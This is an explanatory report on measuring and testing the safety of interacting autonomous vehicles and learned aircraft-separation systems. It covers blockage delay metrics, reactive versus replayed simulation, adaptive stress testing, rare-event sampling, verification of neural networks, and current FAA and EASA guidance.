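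Regulators have started to treat blockage as a safety problem. In July 2026 NHTSA's head called on companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Department of Transportation as saying that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". But the crash-reporting order does not require companies to report such incidents. In December 2025, two Waymos made low-speed contact in San Francisco, and residents could not drive out. Waymo would have had to report the contact if it caused any damage to either car, but would not have had to report that residents were blocked.

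The simplest measure is the share of encounters in which every vehicle gets through within a set time. Cornelisse and colleagues apply a similar measure to each car, scoring it 1 only if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. This score penalises a car for getting stuck, but not for leaving others stuck on the way to its own goal.

Total delay to other road users covers both cases. If a stopped robotaxi blocks a lane for T minutes and q vehicles arrive each minute, those vehicles lose about qT²/2 vehicle-minutes in total, ignoring the time the queue takes to clear. With two arrivals a minute, a six-minute blockage causes 36 vehicle-minutes of delay and a 12-minute blockage causes 144. Because delay grows with the square of the duration, a company could halve its number of stoppages and still cause more delay if the remaining ones lasted twice as long.

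Some of that delay is not the robotaxi's fault, as with the 23 Waymos stuck behind a van on Brannan Street. A fair measure would subtract the delay a competent human driver would have caused in the same place. It should also count delays to ambulances and fire engines separately, because a few minutes matter far more in an emergency than on a commute.

The feasible action-space measure can count blockage too, but not if the default is to stay still, because a stopped car then always scores zero. If the default is to move two cells forward, B scores 0.33 for stopping in the two-agent lane above, because it leaves A with four safe moves instead of six.

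The most useful combination of measures for comparing two policies before deployment is probably the system-wide number of near collisions and the total delay, each broken down by who bears it. A simulator can supply both if it records every vehicle. On public roads, separate companies hold most of the necessary records.

| Measure | Who is covered | Counts induced harm? | Counts deadlock? | Data needed |
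|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | One pair | No | No | Positions and speeds |
| Post-encroachment time | One crossing pair | No | No | Times of entering and leaving the shared area |
| Loss of separation | Every pair, if all are checked | Only compared with a run without the system | No | All positions |
| Risk ratio, equipped aircraft only | The equipped aircraft and those it meets | Only its own | No | The same encounters with and without the system |
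| System-wide risk ratio | Everyone | Yes | No | The same, with all nearby traffic |
| Feasible action-space reduction | Each vehicle's effect on each neighbour | Yes, as lost options | Only if the default is to keep moving | Everyone's possible actions and an agreed default |
| Counterfactual responsibility | Everyone in the model | Yes | Yes, if deadlock is the chosen outcome | A model of what each could have done |
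| Spacing compared with normal traffic | The automated vehicle and each neighbour | No | No | Large recordings of traffic |
| Gao and colleagues' group score | Everyone | Yes, but averaging can hide it | No | All positions |
| NHTSA crash reports | Anyone in a reportable crash | Yes, if the company learns of it | No | Company reports |
| Injury crashes per mile | Anyone in a crash involving the fleet | Mostly only where there was contact | No | Crash records, mileage and a human baseline |
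| Total delay to others | Everyone held up | Delay only | Yes | Traffic records and a human baseline |

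## How can dangerous interactions be found before vehicles are deployed?

Engineers can only score encounters they can produce. Dangerous encounters are rare on public roads and rarer in the air, so engineers search for them in simulators, where the results depend heavily on how the other simulated vehicles behave.

### Recorded traffic that cannot react

The easiest way to simulate neighbouring vehicles is log replay, in which the simulator puts the controlled vehicle into a recorded scene and moves all other traffic exactly as it moved in the recording. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses replay because the traffic is real and the tests are repeatable. But the neighbouring vehicles cannot respond when the controlled vehicle does something the recording car did not.

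Suppose the recording car held a steady 15 m/s, with another car 20 m behind at the same speed. The tested car instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s². Almost any real driver behind it would slow down, but the recorded follower holds its speed and hits the tested car 4.5 seconds later, at a relative speed of 32 km/h.

*AETHER* (2026) tested four driving planners in replayed traffic, where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot react. In these tests, 39–47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into a tested car that had left the recorded path. Of these collisions, 98% were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s². The researchers then used simulated drivers that started in the same places and followed the same routes but could react. In 656 paired runs, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9.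 Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but this increase could be due to chance.

Replay can also hide danger. A recorded driver who gave way to the recording car will give way to the tested car too, however badly the tested car behaves. A recorded car also cannot get stuck in a standoff, because it always drives off at the recorded time.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defends replay because it isolates the controlled vehicle's errors, whereas a crash with a simulated driver may be that driver's fault. This is reasonable for comparing planners, and the four tested in *AETHER* ranked the same with replayed and simulated traffic. But replay removes the interaction that a test of joint behaviour is supposed to measure.

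### Neighbours that respond

The simplest responsive neighbours follow a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces that formula with a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step into plausible movements.

*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested how several learned models of simulated drivers reacted when the automated car departed from the recording. All of them had far fewer collisions with it than replay did, but the most realistic models did not always react best. For example, a model called MTR matched recorded movements less closely than another, CTG, but had fewer collisions and risky approaches. Models that learn by imitating recordings are trained on few examples of a car doing something unexpected.

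Even perfectly simulated human drivers would not reveal some interactions between learned vehicles. To find the honking chain, engineers would have needed to simulate a car park full of Waymos, and to find the Austin standoff they would have needed Zoox's and Tesla's policies as well. Companies are unlikely to give their policies to competitors, but a simulator needs only a policy's actions, so an independent laboratory could run sealed copies together without showing any company another's code.

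### Encounter models for aircraft

Radar recordings contain very few near mid-air collisions, so engineers use the recordings to build a statistical encounter model, which generates new encounters that resemble real traffic.

Researchers measure how often each altitude, airspeed, climb rate and turn rate occurs, how these depend on one another, and how the climb and turn rates change from moment to moment. A model that ignored the dependencies would put slow light aircraft at airliner altitudes. A program then draws starting states for two aircraft, moves the aircraft forward with random changes that match the statistics, and concentrates on pairs that pass close together. It simulates each encounter with and without the avoidance system to calculate the risk ratio. If both aircraft carry a system, each can react to the other.

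A validation study is only as reliable as its assumptions about sensors and pilots. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve notes that such studies have used large sets of encounters but have covered sensor errors and variation between pilots only to a limited extent. This gap is serious because pilots in EUROCONTROL's recordings often failed to follow advisories correctly.

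An encounter model describes the traffic that produced its data. Nobody has years of radar tracks from crowded air-taxi corridors, and three aircraft come close together too rarely to provide good statistics on groups.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of sampling events at random. A learning program, called the adversary, controls plausible events such as a nearby vehicle's turns, a pilot's delay or a sensor error. At each step, the adversary chooses an event, the simulator advances, and the tested system responds as it normally would. The adversary earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for choosing unlikely events, so over many runs it learns to cause failures with the most likely events it can find.

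The score for each event is the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total score. Suppose a collision happens if a pilot ignores an instruction, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It also happens if the pilot responds late (1 in 10) and the neighbouring aircraft unexpectedly levels off (1 in 20). If these last two events are independent, the second path has a probability of 1 in 200. It scores −2.3 in base-10 logarithms, compared with −3 for the first, so the adversary selects it even though it requires two things to go wrong.

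Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance and have since applied it elsewhere. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it to look for ship collisions without access to the tested system's inner workings. For road vehicles, *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) searches a tree of possible events, dividing its effort between promising branches and ones it has hardly tried. The paper describes a shift in the field from finding any failure to finding a variety of meaningful ones. Variety matters because repeated examples of the same crash reveal only one problem.

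The overall failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. A system whose most likely failure has a probability of one in a million may have thousands of other failures that are nearly as likely.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

Rare-event simulation estimates the total failure rate without waiting for failures to occur at their natural frequency. One form, importance sampling, makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose pilots ignore 1% of instructions in reality but 20% in the simulation. Each near collision after an ignored instruction then counts as one-twentieth of a near collision, and each near collision after a followed instruction counts as about 1.24. The cross-entropy method, which appears in the literature surveyed by Katz and colleagues, chooses the exaggerated probabilities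 automatically by repeatedly shifting them towards the values that led to failures.

Blom and colleagues used the other form, splitting, for free flight. Suppose a collision requires six stages, each bringing the aircraft closer together, and one run in ten passes each stage. The collision probability is then one in a million. The program starts 1,000 runs, saves the states of the roughly 100 that pass the first stage, and starts 1,000 new runs from those states. It repeats this at each later stage.

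If the stages are roughly independent, these 6,000 runs estimate the probability to within about 23% (one standard error). Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Both forms save computing time, but neither corrects unrealistic neighbour behaviour in the simulator.

### Adversaries among 30 airliners

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended stress testing to many aircraft at once. In each simulation, 30 Airbus A320s flew along two crossing routes. Most followed a learned separation policy that could change only their speed. Trained adversaries controlled up to five of the others and earned the full reward for getting within three nautical miles of another aircraft. The researchers also varied the speed limits and the number of aircraft that had lost communication and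 held a constant speed.

The table shows how many of the 30 aircraft failed to keep their distance. The first four rows are averages over 200 simulations, and the last three are the highest averages each search found.

| What varied | Guided search | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Two adversaries | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Five adversaries | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Five adversaries, ten aircraft without communication | 13.12 | 9.27 |
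| Minimum speed, no adversaries | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speeds, no adversaries | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed and one, two or five adversaries | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The sixth row is probably the most worrying, because a change in speed limits alone led to more failures than five adversaries did, even though every aircraft ran the same policy and communicated perfectly. The policy could only change speed, so a narrower speed range probably left it too little room to resolve encounters.

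The study gives weaker evidence that combined dangers cause more failures than the sum of their separate effects. Five adversaries alone produced 5.30 failures and the worst minimum speed alone produced 1.60. Together they produced 7.00, which is close to the sum of 6.90. In the fourth row, about a third of the failures came from encounters in which neither aircraft was running the tested policy.

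Some failures did spread to pairs of aircraft that both ran the tested policy. With two adversaries and two aircraft out of communication, trained adversaries caused 0.42 of these failures per simulation, compared with 0.19 for random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that the adversaries pushed the other aircraft into each other. Trained adversaries also caused more of these failures than random ones in nine of the 12 combinations with lost communication, but random ones caused more with five adversaries and full communication.

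The study did not penalize these adversaries for implausible behavior, so it shows which failures determined saboteurs could cause, but not which are likely in ordinary traffic. Newer searches could estimate those likelihoods, but the ship study still tests a single system and treats everything else as its surroundings.

### Ten designs make 55 pairings

Testing different makers' vehicles together quickly becomes a large task as the number of designs grows. With k designs, there are k(k + 1)/2 possible pairs and k(k + 1)(k + 2)/6 possible groups of three, counting those that include the same design more than once.

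| Designs | Pairings | Groupings of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 55 | 220 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,540 |

When one of ten companies updates its software, 10 pairings and 55 groupings of three need testing again. If the old version stays on the road while the new one rolls out, 11 designs are temporarily in use, which makes 66 pairings. Once all ten companies have updated, every earlier result is out of date.

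Each pairing also needs many encounters. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Three million encounters without a failure would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a pairing fails less than once in a million encounters. Testing 55 pairings this way takes 165 million encounters, and testing 220 groupings of three takes another 660 million. For 95% confidence in all 55 pairings at once, engineers would need about seven million encounters per pairing.

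Pooling the results would be misleading because a large total can hide how little each pairing was tested. If engineers spread three million encounters evenly over 55 pairings, each pairing gets about 54,500. A pairing that fails once in 20,000 encounters then has a 6.5% chance of showing no failures.

Simulators can produce this many encounters, but public roads cannot produce them quickly enough. If two companies' cars met 1,000 times a day, three million encounters would take more than eight years, and both companies would have changed their software long before then. The formula also requires the encounters to be independent, which a million slight variations on one junction are not.

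A shared contract of the kind described earlier could reduce the work, because engineers would test each of the ten designs against it instead of testing all 55 pairings thoroughly. They would still need some cross-play, because a contract protects only against failures that its writers anticipated.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification covers every input in a chosen range, so it can rule out failures that tests could miss. In many collision-avoidance networks, each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can check exactly. A verification program rules out large groups of patterns at once until it finds an input that breaks the required property or proves that none exists.

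In 2017, researchers at Stanford used this approach on 45 networks that imitated the ACAS Xu table. They proved, for example, that one network always advised a strong right turn when an intruder was near and approaching from the left. They also found inputs for which networks violated other properties.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar check of a Boeing network, using a program called Marabou. The check confirmed that the controlled aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction when the two were dangerously close (less than 2,750 m apart). But it also revealed that the controlled aircraft did not turn away when an oncoming intruder was at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

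Ordinary software checks would be poor at finding dangerous interactions. Engineers usually measure how much of a program their tests have run, but Cofer notes that a few tests can easily run every part of a neural network without revealing unintended behaviour.

These proofs cover the network's advice at one moment, usually with one intruder. To prove that the aircraft will miss each other, engineers must also account for how both move after each piece of advice. A second intruder adds its own distance, angle, heading and speed, so a network like those for ACAS Xu would need nine inputs instead of five. If the intruder also runs a network, the program has to analyse both networks together.

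### What aviation authorities ask for

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. For the first kind, each new version needs its own safety assurance, and the developer must consider the full range of operating conditions. A software update to a nearby vehicle could reasonably count as a change in those conditions, but the roadmap does not mention this case. It has no specific requirements for interacting learned systems.

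Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that analysing a model in isolation is not enough, because the model interacts with other components and its environment. Their FAA-sponsored report, which is not FAA policy, develops this argument for a hypothetical system that keeps one aircraft aligned with a runway. The FAA had no draft aircraft-certification policy open for comment on 28 September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

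Europe is further along with formal rules but has not finished them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

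In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance, with comments due by 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, both of which matter for learned separation. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) suggests questions for applicants about the system's purpose, its data, abnormal conditions, the human role and monitoring in service, but none about how one AI system will behave around another.

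Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose SAFE-RL, a framework of 17 questions that developers must answer with evidence. They added five questions, including one on multi-agent training, after feedback from two reviewers with experience of small drones. One reviewer then applied the framework to keeping drones apart. The question about training is a useful start, but a developer could answer it by describing self-play, which wouldn't show how its drones behave around other companies' drones.

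Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's suggested questions call for tests between different makers' learned aircraft. On roads, a manufacturer could include such tests in the safety case that the new UN rules require, but only if a competitor supplied a car or a sealed copy of its driving policy.
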